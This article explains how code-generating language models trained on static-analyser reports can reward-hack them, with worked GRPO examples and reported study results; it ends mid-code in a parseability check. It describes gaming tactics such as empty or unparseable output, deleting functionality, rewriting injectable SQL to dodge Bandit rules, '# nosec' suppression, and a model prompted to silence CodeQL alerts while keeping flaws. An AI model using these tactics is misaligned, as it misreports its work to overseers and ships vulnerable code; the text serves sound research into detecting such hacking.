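# Reward hacking of static analysers by code-generating models

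## How a static analyser's report becomes a training reward

Reward hacking of static analysers can occur when developers train a language model to write secure code and use a static analyser's security report as the score. A static analyser inspects source code without running it and reports patterns or data flows that match its rules. If an empty report earns the full score, a model can earn it by writing a secure program, but also by writing one that does nothing, leaves out the function the task asked for, or keeps the flaw in a form the rules miss.

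Lunghi, Djire and colleagues point out in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) that language models write a growing share of production code, that much of it is insecure, and that people review less of it by hand. A score from a static analyser is therefore appealing as a training reward. But an analyser can return an empty report for insecure code as well as secure code, and the reward then credits both. Insecure code with an empty report does not show that the model learned to write it for the reward. Showing that requires evidence from training runs.

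### One lookup, three analysers

Suppose the task is to write a web page that looks up a user by name in an SQLite database (SQLite is a small database engine that Python supports out of the box). A first attempt might be:

```python
@app.route("/user")
def find_user():
    name = request.args["name"]
    cur = sqlite3.connect("app.db").cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)
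    return str(cur.fetchone())
```

The function pastes whatever the visitor typed into the text of a database query. That works for `alice`. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, and gets a stranger's record. This is SQL injection. The repair takes one line:

```python
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
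```

Here the question mark is a placeholder. The database library handles the name separately from the query, so quote marks in the name can't change the query.

An analyser usually starts by turning the source text into a syntax tree, a nested structure in which every expression and statement is a node. Python's standard library module *ast* builds such trees. In the tree for the first attempt, the fifth line of the function's code is a call node for `execute`. Its argument is a node for the `%` operation, with a constant string on the left and the variable `name` on the right. The tree does not include comments. An analyser can build a tree only if the text is parseable, meaning that it follows the language's grammar.

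Bandit, an open-source tool for Python, runs small checks called plugins on the nodes of this tree. Its check for SQL injection, B608, searches for strings that resemble SQL inside a string-building operation such as `%`, `+` or `.format`. A match alone produces a low-confidence result, but the confidence rises to medium if the string is in a call to `execute` or `executemany`. For the lookup, Bandit should therefore report B608 at the `execute` line, with medium severity, medium confidence and a reference to CWE-89.

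A finding is a single problem reported by a static analyser, tied to a rule and a line of code. It may cite an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of software weakness types, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. A report with no findings is called clean, regardless of why there are none.

The analyser's settings affect which findings count. In Bandit's own sample output, a finding gets only low confidence when the program first assigns the query string to a variable. Lunghi and colleagues had a model repair its finished code using Bandit's report, and kept only results of at least medium severity and confidence. Under that reasonable filter, first assigning the lookup's query string to a variable would remove the finding but leave the program just as vulnerable.

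Semgrep uses declarative rules that look like the code they match, with placeholders for the parts that can vary. Three dots stand for any sequence of items, and a name that begins with a dollar sign stands for any expression, so `$CUR.execute("..." % $X)` would match the vulnerable line. The tool does more than search text. For example, according to Semgrep, it substitutes known constants, so a pattern for printing the number 2 also matches code that stores 2 in a variable and prints the variable.

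Semgrep can also do taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program. A taint rule lists sources, where untrusted data comes in, and sinks, the functions that are dangerous to call with it. It can also list sanitisers, which clean the data on the way. A finding means that data can get from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitiser. Sources, sinks and sanitisers are all specified as patterns, so if a rule names `sanitize_input(...)` as a sanitiser, Semgrep stops tracking the data at any matching call, regardless of what the function does. The basic analysis tracks data only within a single function, and tracking across functions requires Semgrep's Pro version.

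CodeQL, which GitHub maintains, focuses on data flow. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* explains that the tool first extracts the code into a relational database that holds the syntax tree, a graph of how data moves and a graph of the order in which statements can run. It then runs queries against the database and turns the results into messages. One of GitHub's queries, *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, should find a path in the lookup from the web request through `name` to `execute`, and report it under CWE-89.

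The example includes a web request because CodeQL's query needs a source of untrusted data. GitHub's *Code scanning is now more adaptable to your codebase* (2023), a notice about the Java version, says that the default sources are remote ones such as HTTP requests. Tweag (2025), in a walkthrough of CodeQL, explains that an attacker who already controls local files has little left to gain. If the same lookup is written as a plain function, `def find_user(name):`, with no web code around it, the file no longer contains a source, so the default query has no path to report. Bandit still flags the line because B608 doesn't check where `name` comes from.

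In the GitHub thread *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user reported that Bandit had flagged a function that assembled a query string and CodeQL had not. A maintainer replied that CodeQL treats code that only builds and returns a string as safe. For CodeQL to report an injection, user-controlled data has to enter the string, and the string has to reach a place that executes it. The maintainer added that, as far as they could tell, CodeQL had no model of the data-handling library Pandas, which was at least one reason for the missing result. They guessed that Bandit's cruder approach yields more results and probably more false alarms.

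Many training and test tasks are short functions with no surrounding code. A query that works well on a whole web application may have very little to match in ten lines of generated code.

### False alarms and misses

A false positive is a finding on code that is fine, and a false negative is a flaw the analyser misses. Bandit's B608 check can produce false positives. SQL placeholders can stand for values but not for table names, so a programmer who wants to read from one of two fixed tables often writes `"SELECT name FROM " + table`. If `table` can only be one of those two names, injection is impossible, but Bandit still flags the line.

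Semgrep defines a false negative as code that a rule "should have found". That definition is too narrow for someone who wants secure programs, because it leaves out flaws that no rule covers. Lunghi and colleagues say that pattern rules cannot detect business logic flaws, missing authorisation checks or weaknesses that depend on runtime behaviour. The repaired lookup may well be missing an authorisation check. It resists injection, but it still returns any user's record to any visitor who knows the name.

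It is not always clear what counts as a miss. In an example from *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), a generated function takes the name of a shell script and runs it. CodeQL reported nothing, even with GitHub's extended rules. The paper counts this as a missed command injection and attributes it to incomplete rules. Part of the explanation may be that CodeQL treats only remote data as untrusted by default, and the script name is a bare function argument. One could also object that the task was to run the script provided, so the supposed flaw is the behaviour the task asked for. Similar disputes arise whenever two scanners, or a scanner and a human expert, disagree about the same program.

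*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe for secure code generation, gives some idea of the gap between known flaws and those an analyser reports. Liu and colleagues gathered 8,005 candidate snippets of Python from a public vulnerability database, using the versions of packages from just before a security fix. CodeGuru, Amazon's analyser, confirmed a vulnerability in 1,934 of them, or 24%. The rest can't all be counted as misses, because a snippet cut out of its package may no longer contain the whole flaw, and CodeGuru was set to report only issues of medium severity and above. Still, the result suggests that a clean report on a fragment is weak evidence of safety.

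### From report to reward

Reinforcement learning for code starts from a model that can already write programs. Researchers call the model under training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. In each training step, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the training system draws a batch of prompts, uses the policy to generate several programs for each, and scores every program. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and starts again with new prompts. The score is the only feedback the model receives, so it need not be given a correct answer.

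Two algorithms for the adjustment come up throughout this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates how much better or worse each output did than expected, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each output with the other outputs for the same prompt. If the programs for one prompt have scores r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of program i, meaning the direction and strength of the push it gets, is

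Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. The simplest reward that an analyser can supply is all-or-nothing:

R(program) = 1 if the analyser reports no findings, and 0 otherwise.

Yao, Wang and colleagues define the analyser part of their reward this way in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), and train with PPO. Liu and colleagues use 0–1 scores with GRPO.

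Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the lookup task and one gets a clean report. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the clean program has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If four of the eight had been clean, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. If all eight programs have the same score, the prompt provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues compensate by drawing more prompts. When only half the prompts in one batch gave mixed scores, the next batch contains twice as many as the update needs. A program with one finding scores zero, just as a program with ten does, so the reward gives no credit for partial repair.

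The choice of analyser behind the formula matters. Yao and colleagues found CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on their security benchmark and built their own detector, which traces data from user inputs to dangerous calls much as CodeQL does. They set it up to catch more vulnerabilities with less precision, so some good programs score zero. They argue that a stricter detector pushes the model towards code that is easier to reason about. False positives seem the better error for a training signal, since a false negative rewards the model for a vulnerability.

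### Why developers want this reward

The most obvious attraction of a static analyser is that it takes few resources, since it needs neither a running application nor test inputs. It can still be slow. Liu and colleagues at first found the delay unacceptable because the analyser took so long to start up for each response. They then packed many programs into one request, as if they were files in one repository, and could scan thousands of snippets in less than a minute.

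An analyser also needs no reference solution. The older approach of fine-tuning on examples requires people to collect and check vulnerability-free code, which Yao and colleagues describe as labour-intensive and costly. Tests are also hard to obtain, and Dai and colleagues observe that most security datasets have none. The well-known CyberSecEval consists of function fragments that are hard to run, and SecurityEval has 130 tasks and no reference code. Dai and colleagues made tests for a third dataset, with an average of 7.5 per task. A language model proposed the inputs and the dataset's reference solutions supplied the expected outputs, so this method only works where reference solutions exist.

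A static analyser also checks for far more kinds of weakness than most test suites do, since a single scan applies every rule at once. The CWE list had 943 entries when Liu and colleagues wrote, too many for anyone to write a security test for each one on every task. The analyser's coverage is still limited, as CodeGuru has 131 documented Python detectors and some of them correspond to no CWE entry.

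A static analyser's report is a good candidate for a proxy reward, a measurable score that developers use in training in place of their actual goal. Reward hacking means learning to raise the proxy in a way that does not serve the goal. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In code generation, the crudest form is degenerate output: refusals and empty, comment-only, stub or broken code that earn a score without attempting the task.

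Functional tests are an obvious counterweight to the analyser because they run the program and check that it does what the task asks. A functional test for the lookup would put Alice and Bob in a database, request `alice`, and compare the result. An empty file fails this test, but the vulnerable and repaired versions both pass, so checking security requires something like a request for `' OR '1'='1`. Such a test or exploit counts as an independent oracle if it played no part in training or guiding the model. Liu and colleagues also call CodeGuru an oracle, but it isn't independent because it supplies the reward.

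Developers can combine the two kinds of check in the reward, for example by using the tests as a gate, so that a program receives no other reward unless it passes them. In evaluation, the figure to look for is the joint rate, the share of all tasks for which the same program both works and is secure. The separate rates can be much higher. On one of Yao and colleagues' security benchmarks, an untrained model with seven billion parameters passed the detector on 39% of tasks and the functional tests on 30%, but passed both on only 11%.

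## Why a clean report can be earned without working or secure code

A report is clean if it contains no findings, so a file with no code gets a clean report automatically. Working code for the lookup task, however, must include a function that runs the right query and returns the right record.

### What the reward accepts

If A(y) is the set of findings that an analyser reports on an output y, the all-or-nothing reward r(y) is 1 when A(y) is empty and 0 otherwise.

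Let C be the set of outputs that score 1, and let G be the set developers want, namely programs that both work and are secure. C and G overlap, but each contains outputs the other lacks. Training on r would be harmless if they were the same set.

Some working, secure programs, such as a query that reads from one of two fixed tables, trigger a false positive, so the reward discourages the model from writing them. Reward hacking concerns outputs that get a clean report but fail to do the task, contain a flaw that the analyser misses, or do both.

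Deleting code is usually an easy way to get into C, because most rules match dangerous code that is present, though deleting a sanitiser can create a finding. Adding a missing protection often doesn't raise the score. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in generated code, notes that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. The repaired lookup therefore scores 1 whether or not it checks that the visitor is allowed to see the record.

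The contents of C also depend on the analyser. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a function that takes a login token from request headers and unpacks it with Python's pickle format, which lets an attacker run code of their choice. Bandit flagged the function but CodeQL reported nothing, so the same program would score 0 with Bandit and 1 with CodeQL. Tessa and colleagues think the function's error handling broke CodeQL's tracking. A simpler explanation may be that the headers arrive as an ordinary function argument, which CodeQL does not treat as untrusted by default.

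### Five ways to clear the lookup

In the injectable lookup, Bandit's finding is on this line:

```python
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)
```

Using a placeholder for the name removes both the finding and the flaw, but at least five other changes can produce a clean report without giving the developer a working, secure lookup.

One is to break the syntax, for example by leaving off the last bracket:

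```python
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name
```

When Python can't parse a program, an analyser that needs a syntax tree has nothing to run its rules on. If the analyser then returns an empty list of findings and the training system only counts findings, the program scores 1.

Another is to write no code at all, or only a comment:

```python
# Look up a user by name.
```

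An empty file is valid Python, so a syntax check would not exclude it. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) notes, when explaining its reward, that empty code "would always be 'safe'". Tessa and colleagues hypothesise that empty functions and stubs could earn high security scores in the same way, but they did not measure this.

The model can also keep the function and remove the behaviour that caused the trouble:

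```python
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users")
    return str(cur.fetchone())
```

This version ignores the name and returns whichever user comes first. Injection is impossible because nothing the visitor types reaches the query. A weak functional test could miss the problem. If the test adds Alice to the database before Bob and then asks for `alice`, the program will probably return the right record.

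The fourth change keeps the flaw and alters the form that the rule looks for:

```python
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '[NAME]'".replace("[NAME]", name))
```

The visitor's text still ends up inside the query, and `' OR '1'='1` still works. Bandit used to report nothing for this code. In *Why replace() is not considered a SQL injection vector*, the user EduardoThums asked why other ways of building the string triggered a warning but this one did not. In response, the developers extended the rule starting with version 1.7.7 (*Flag str.replace as possible sql injection*, 2023), but gave every such finding low confidence because `replace` has many harmless uses. A training system that counts only findings of at least medium confidence would therefore still give this program full marks.

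Bandit had a similar gap with f-strings, Python's notation for placing variables inside a string. The tool checked the pieces of the string separately, and a query could be split so that no piece looked enough like SQL to match, according to a Bandit pull request. Developers can close such gaps one at a time, but someone replying to EduardoThums pointed out that an injectable string can be built in more convoluted ways.

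Tools that follow data flow can also miss vulnerabilities. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) studied 172 flows of untrusted data that CodeQL correctly reports in vulnerable JavaScript packages. They showed Claude Opus 4.7 the alert for each flow but none of CodeQL's rules. The model had to rewrite one function so that the flaw stayed, the alert disappeared and the change looked like routine maintenance. With three attempts per flow, it silenced 26.2% of the alerts, for about $0.51 each. One author checked every rewrite by hand, and a second rechecked all the successful ones.

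In 63 of the 70 successful rewrites, the rule in question no longer reported anything in the function, so these rewrites would also satisfy an all-or-nothing reward for that rule. The median rewrite changed only three lines. When the same model tidied up the same functions without seeing the alert, none of its 516 rewrites silenced an alert. Rewrites that hide a flaw therefore seem close to ordinary code, but a model that isn't looking for them may rarely produce one.

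A model can append `# nosec` to the flagged line. Bandit's *Configuration* page says that Bandit does not report results on lines with this comment, so a training system should disable these comments with the `--ignore-nosec` option.

### One update worked by hand

Suppose the policy writes four outputs for the lookup prompt: the repaired lookup, the injectable lookup, an empty file and the version with the missing bracket. If the training system counts every report without findings as a success, the outputs score 1, 0, 1 and 1, respectively.

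The mean is 0.75. The standard deviation is

√((3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433.

Under GRPO, each output that scored 1 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.577, and the injectable lookup gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.732. (Some software divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, which gives +0.5 and −1.5 but doesn't affect the argument.) The table compares these advantages with those the same outputs would get if only working, secure programs scored 1.

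| Output | Analyser score | Advantage | Score for working and secure | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired lookup | 1 | +0.577 | 1 | +1.732 |
| Injectable lookup | 0 | −1.732 | 0 | −0.577 |
| Empty file | 1 | +0.577 | 0 | −0.577 |
| Missing bracket | 1 | +0.577 | 0 | −0.577 |

The analyser score gives the repaired lookup and the empty file the same advantage. The update makes three outputs more likely, and two of them do nothing useful. It makes only the injectable lookup less likely, even though that code returns the right record for a non-malicious visitor.

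If the injectable lookup were missing from the group, every score would be 1 and every advantage 0. Once a policy writes only empty files, it therefore gets no signal to stop, because all its outputs get the same score.

A constant score can have a more innocent cause. In the pilot evaluation for *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a proposal to train on both tests and Bandit findings, Bandit reported nothing on any generated program, so every model got a security score of 1.0 and the score could not distinguish between them. *SecureCodeRL* weights functionality at 0.6 and security at 0.4, and notes that many generated programs fail all their tests. Under the plain test score that the paper starts from, a program that fails every test but has a clean report still earns 0.4.

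### Why training may drift towards empty output

A model can come to prefer the empty file because it gets a clean report more reliably than a genuine attempt does. The single update doesn't explain this preference, since it reinforces the repaired lookup equally. Let p be the probability that a genuine attempt gets a clean report. Attempting the task then earns an average reward of p, while writing nothing always earns 1. In the group above, the three outputs that attempted the lookup averaged 0.67.

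The difference, 1 − p, can be large. Yao and colleagues' untrained model passed the detector on only 39% of tasks in one benchmark. If all its outputs were genuine attempts, p was 0.39, and switching to empty files would have raised its average security score by 0.61. Learning to write secure code would also raise the score, but each task needs a different solution. The same empty file passes the detector on every task, so what the model learns on one prompt carries over easily to the next.

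A strong starting model may avoid this. If its genuine attempts nearly always get clean reports, p is close to 1 and an empty file scores little better than a genuine attempt. The model may also write empty files so rarely that training has almost nothing to reinforce. If one output in a thousand is empty, a group of eight contains an empty one only about 0.8% of the time. This protection is weaker on hard prompts. When seven genuine attempts all have findings and the eighth output is empty, training strongly reinforces the empty one because it is the only success in the group.

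The same reasoning applies to flaws that a model hides by changing the code pattern that CodeQL detects. Unlike the model in Cao and colleagues' experiment, the policy never sees CodeQL's alert, so it can learn only from rewrites that it happens to sample. Cao and colleagues also had their model tidy code without the alert, and the result suggests that such rewrites are rare. This evidence is limited because their model edited existing JavaScript, whereas a policy in training writes many thousands of new programs.

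Developers can also penalise the policy for drifting away from the starting model. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved, multiplied by a strength β. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

With a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of every output with a clean report by the same factor, so the proportions among those outputs don't change. If the starting model wrote 500 secure lookups for every empty file, the ideal policy would too, and the probability that clean outputs gained would come from programs with findings. Without the penalty, a policy that writes only empty files scores as well as any other policy whose reports are always clean. Actual training only approximates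 the ideal policy, and a small penalty weight β gives little protection. The penalty also can't improve on the starting proportions, so injectable programs that the analyser misses keep their share of the clean outputs.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* more directly compares each program with what the starting model wrote for the same prompt, and discourages large differences in length and structure. It does this because its security score comes from a model trained to detect vulnerabilities, which has the same problem with empty code as an analyser. An empty file would score badly on this comparison, but a three-line change that hides a flaw would probably score well.

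### Credited output and learned output

An empty file with a score of 1 shows that the reward is faulty, but not that the model wrote the file because of the reward. Models also produce empty, broken and insecure code without being trained on an analyser's report.

One example is enough to show that a reward credits bad output, provided it includes the output, the clean report and evidence that the program fails. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a model was asked for a program to write a list of files. Its program worked but had a path traversal flaw, which lets outside input reach directories it shouldn't. They then applied CodeGuard+, a method that steers the model's choice of words towards secure code. The new program contained only imports and a function declaration, and they say it would pass every security test.

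Dai and colleagues found more cases like this example when they examined four methods for making generated code more secure. They looked at cases where a working but insecure program had become "secure" and stopped working. For the model whose outputs they inspected by hand, the method had removed the vulnerable code in 60% to 92% of these cases, depending on the method. None of the four methods uses an analyser's report as a reward in reinforcement learning, so these cases show bad output receiving credit but can't show that a model learned to exploit such a reward.

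A claim about learning needs more evidence, and the test for a single output in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) is a useful starting point. The paper studies programs that tamper with the software that tests them. It counts a submission as a confirmed hack only if the submission contains a known way of tampering, passes the weak evaluator and fails a stricter one. Tampering code alone isn't enough because the code may never run or the solution may be correct anyway, and a submission can fail the stricter evaluator for unrelated reasons.

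For an analyser reward, the weak evaluator is the clean report, and the stricter one would be functional tests and an independent oracle. The suspected mechanism might be a missing function or a query in a form that the rules don't cover. Meeting these conditions classifies only a single output. To show that the model learned to produce such outputs, researchers would have to give the same prompts to the starting model and to later versions, and find that the outputs become more common as the reward rises. A comparison run without the analyser reward would help rule out other causes, such as training that damages the model in general.

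Empty output has several ordinary causes. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, treats an empty submission as a failure of capability, timing or format, not as reward hacking. It still records how often empty submissions occur, because differences in this rate between versions of the model can distort other comparisons. An increase in empty files would be more suspicious with an analyser reward, since they earn full marks. Researchers would still have to check for ordinary causes, such as a length limit cutting off the model's answers.

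Two training studies claim that their models learned to get clean reports without writing working code. Yao and colleagues report that a model trained only for quality began to produce empty code or comments. Liu and colleagues say that models learned that writing no code is always "secure".

Learned concealment of a flaw would be harder to establish, because it would require showing that the training analyser's findings fell while the programs remained exploitable. A second analyser may not be enough to reveal this, so a working exploit would be better evidence. When Cao and colleagues ran two other tools on rewrites that had removed a CodeQL alert, 53% of those within the scope of all three tools went undetected by all of them. The prompt in their experiment told the model to make the alert disappear, so the result does not demonstrate learned concealment.

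### How often it happens

Because C and G differ, a model can earn the reward without doing what developers want. The difference doesn't show how often this will happen, and hand checks of clean reports have found very different rates.

*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL with manual inspection on 40 generated programs, 20 with CodeQL findings and 20 without. The two methods agreed on 37. The published error rates imply that 18 of the 20 clean reports were correct. Dai and colleagues checked programs from SVEN, a method that fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure examples. CodeQL reported nothing on 40 programs, but 19 of those had a vulnerability.

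The choice of rules and tasks may explain much of the difference, though both samples are small. The model-editing paper used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of which other researchers had written for the specific scenarios in earlier benchmarks. Dai and colleagues used a broad set of short Python tasks, in which CodeQL may often have found no source of untrusted data to follow.

An estimate of the share of flaws an analyser misses might not hold during training, even if it is reliable for ordinary programs. Reinforcement learning that rewards clean reports makes programs with clean reports more common, including any that are clean because of a gap in the analyser's rules. An analyser that misses 10% of flaws in a model's normal output could miss far more after the model has trained against it, or about the same share if the model never finds the gaps.

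## What analysers report on code they cannot parse

A model that leaves a bracket off the lookup earns the full reward only if the analyser's report on the broken file looks like its report on a secure one. With Bandit and Semgrep, the two reports usually look alike if the training system reads only the list of findings. CodeQL gives a clearer signal when it finds no code at all, but it can also finish successfully after reading only part of a program.

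### Bandit

Bandit can't build a syntax tree from the broken lookup, so none of its plugins run. It lists the file as skipped, gives the syntax error as the reason and moves on. In the JSON report, skipped files appear under `errors` and findings under `results`, so `results` is empty.

The exit status, the number a program returns when it ends, doesn't show that Bandit skipped a file. Bandit returns a non-zero code when it has findings. Parsons (2017), in *Exit code should be 0 for successful program completion*, asked for zero whenever Bandit finishes normally. The reply was that the non-zero code is intentional because it lets an automated pipeline detect findings without parsing the report. A skipped file produces no findings, so the run ends with 0, as it would for a secure program.

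Bandit parses an empty file without error. The syntax tree has nothing to check, so Bandit reports no findings and doesn't list the file as skipped.

Bandit can also fail to parse a program that works. PyCQA, the group that maintains Bandit, explains that the tool relies on Python's own *ast* module, which can only parse code that is valid in the Python version it comes from. Consider this version of the vulnerable line:

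```python
    cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{request.args["name"]}'")
```

Since Python 3.12, an expression inside an f-string may reuse the string's own quote marks. Python 3.11 treats this as a syntax error. If a training system runs its functional tests under 3.12 and Bandit under 3.11, a program that uses such an f-string to build an SQL query can pass the tests while being open to SQL injection, and Bandit reports no findings because it can't parse the file. Functional tests therefore don't catch every program that the analyser failed to parse.

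### Semgrep

According to Semgrep's *CLI reference*, invalid syntax in the scanned code produces exit code 3 only with the `--strict` option, which is off by default. Otherwise, a completed `semgrep scan` returns 0 whether or not it has findings, unless the user adds `--error`. By default, a secure program, one vulnerable to injection and one that Semgrep couldn't parse can therefore all produce exit code 0.

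Semgrep's JSON report lists findings under `results`, problems with the scan under `errors` and scanned files under `paths`. The format's specification has separate error types for syntax errors and partial parsing, and a partial parsing error lists the pieces of code that Semgrep skipped. Semgrep may still report the injection in a partly parsed file if the skipped code is elsewhere in the file.

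According to Semgrep, a parsing error usually affects only a particular rule, file or language. Missing one file leaves most of a thousand-file repository analysed, but a generated program is often a single file, so one error can leave the whole program unanalysed.

Semgrep can also skip code that parses. By default it ignores files larger than a million bytes, gives each rule five seconds per file, and abandons a file once three rules have timed out. A short generated function is unlikely to reach these limits. Crashes are a more realistic problem for a training system that copies its settings from an automated build, where Semgrep returns exit code 0 even after an internal error.

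Some tools let users treat an incomplete scan as a failure. Mondoo's *CLI reference* describes a `--strict` option that returns code 4 if a scan error, such as a timeout, caused the scanner to skip any file. Developers have to know about such options and turn them on.

### CodeQL

CodeQL may detect missing source code when it extracts a program into its database. GitHub's *Exit codes* assigns 32 to runs in which the extractor found no code to analyse, and 2 to general failures, including internal extractor errors. Exit code 33 means at least one query timed out, although CodeQL still produces results for the queries that finished. The list has no exit code for a file that CodeQL read only in part. It also doesn't specify whether an empty source file counts as no code, so developers would have to test that case.

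CodeQL returns one exit code for a whole run. If a developer put many programs into one run, as Liu and colleagues did with CodeGuru, one unreadable program among thousands of readable ones wouldn't trigger code 32.

### How "not analysed" becomes "secure"

A simple reward script might contain these two lines:

```python
report = json.loads(analyser_output)
reward = 1 if len(report["results"]) == 0 else 0
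```

The script works with the JSON from either Bandit or Semgrep. Suppose Semgrep can't parse the broken lookup and produces this report, shortened here:

```json
{"errors": [{"type": "Syntax error", "level": "warn", "path": "lookup.py"}],
 "results": []}
```

The script never reads `errors`, where Semgrep recorded the failure, so it gives a reward of 1. A script that catches every exception and returns an empty list of findings also treats a failed analysis as a clean result when an analyser crashes or produces no report.

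A perfect security score, such as those in the *SecureCodeRL* pilot, is therefore hard to interpret without a parse rate.

*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in security scanners built around language models. When such a scanner reports nothing, the code may be clean, the model may have missed a flaw, or the flawed code may never have reached the model. Evron argues that "not analysed" should be a separate result from "clean". A reward script could likewise return "findings", "no findings" or "not analysed".

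### Ten years of C and C++ code

Incomplete scans are common on real code. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) collected 20,000 cases from 1,116 open-source C and C++ projects, with 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 fixed cases for each year from 2016 to 2025. They ran Semgrep, three releases of CodeQL and three releases of Infer, a Meta analyser that monitors a project's build to find the code to examine. Because people wrote this code, the study shows how the tools behave but not what models learn.

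All 20,000 Semgrep runs reported success, even though Semgrep scanned no files in 113 of them. Semgrep recorded at least one parsing problem or timeout in 15,590 (78.96%) of the 19,744 cases in the main analysis. Partial parsing affected 13,150 cases, syntax errors 2,603 and rule timeouts 3,738, and some cases had more than one of these problems.

Tang and colleagues treated a successful run with no findings as a prediction that the code was not vulnerable, much as a simple reward script would. They counted only findings in the files under study that had at least warning severity. The table uses their counts to show how often Semgrep ran successfully with no such findings, and how many of those runs were on vulnerable cases.

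| What Semgrep recorded | Cases | Clean reports | Vulnerable cases among the clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diagnostic | 4,045 | 2,747 (68%) | 1,371 (50%) |
| Parsing problem only | 11,852 | 6,681 (56%) | 3,376 (51%) |
| Rule timeout only | 366 | 168 (46%) | 86 (51%) |
| Parsing problem and timeout | 3,372 | 717 (21%) | 371 (52%) |
| No files scanned | 109 | 109 (100%) | 70 (64%) |

Semgrep scanned nothing in 109 cases and reported no problems in any of them, but 70 were vulnerable. An all-or-nothing reward would have given all 109 full marks.

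Partly parsed cases had fewer clean reports than cases without diagnostics, so developers can't assume that a partly parsed file will come back clean. Tang and colleagues warn that the two groups contain different files and projects, so the difference doesn't show that parsing problems produce findings.

Even when Semgrep recorded no diagnostics, a clean report provided almost no information about whether a case came from before or after the security fix, so successful parsing alone is not a reason to trust it. The last column shows that about half of these clean reports were for vulnerable cases, about the same share as among all cases. Clean reports may be uninformative partly because many findings were unrelated to the fix. A single generic rule produced 63% of the findings that counted.

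Individual cases show how parsing errors could hide a match. One security fix for libxml2, a library for reading XML, adds a call to `memset`, a function that fills memory. One of Semgrep's rules should flag any such call, but Semgrep reported nothing, and its diagnostics recorded syntax errors spanning the file. Those errors may well explain the miss, although the study doesn't prove it.

The other tools could also report success without having analysed the code. With Infer 1.1, 5,347 cases ended as successes even though the original attempt had captured no code. One was a vulnerable 2021 version of QEMU, a program that emulates computers. On the original attempt, Infer logged that there was nothing to compile or analyse, but the case still ended as a success with no findings.

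CodeQL sometimes caught this kind of failure. In six attempts, the build script ran no compiler because it treated object files already in the repository as the output of a new build. When Tang and colleagues reproduced the mistake, the script exited successfully each time. In the original attempts, CodeQL returned code 32 because it had detected no source code. However, a CodeQL run could succeed with partial extraction. One successful run on BlueZ, Linux's Bluetooth software, completed 152 of its 464 extraction commands and only partly completed the other 312.

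The setup of the machine that runs the analyser can also cause a failure. CodeQL 2.20.0 can analyse C code without building it, but only if it finds Clang or Microsoft's compiler. On a test machine with only GCC, it failed with exit code 2. If a training system had the same setup and treated a missing report as an empty one, every program would score 1 and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

### Gaps inside a file that parses

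A file can parse without errors and still contain code that the analyser doesn't examine. Evron's catalogue of 13 ways in which 12 open-source scanners drop code or findings includes unparsed blocks. Evron placed the same command injection in an ordinary Rust function and inside `fuzz_target!`, a macro, which the compiler expands into other code. OpenAnt, a scanner Evron helps maintain, extracted the function but ignored the macro's contents. Code that a program reaches only through such a block can then look unused and also disappear from the analysis.

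Other tools in the catalogue use CodeQL in a mode that captures code only while the project compiles, so they miss any code that the build leaves out. This is harmless if that code never runs, but it matters if the analyser's build uses different settings from the real one. Evron documents how these gaps arise but makes no claim about how common they are.

A rough equivalent in Python is to store code in a string and pass it to `exec`. The syntax tree then contains the string but not the structure of the code inside it. Bandit checks for `exec` itself, so it should still report this, but a parse check would not detect it.

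### A parseability check

A training system can detect most unread programs by doing five things in order.

1. Extract the code from the model's response. Models often put code between Markdown markers, with an explanation around it. If the script passes the explanation to the analyser too, the file will probably not parse. If a length limit cuts off the closing marker, a strict extraction script may find no code and save an empty file.
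2. Require that the extracted code is not empty.
3. Parse or compile the code with the version of the language that the task specifies. In Python, compiling is slightly stricter and doesn't run the program. For example, `ast.parse` accepts a `return` statement outside any function, but `compile` rejects it.
4. Run the analyser under the same version and read its error list as well as its findings. A non-zero exit code or a missing report also counts as "not analysed", unless the code only signals findings.
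5. Confirm that the analyser scanned the file and that the expected function was in the code it analysed.

For Python, the language's standard library is enough for the second and third steps, and for finding the function by name:

```python
def check(code, expected):
    if not code.strip():
        return "empty"
    try:
        compile(code, "answer.py", "exec")
        tree = ast.parse(code)
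    except Exception:
        return "cannot parse"
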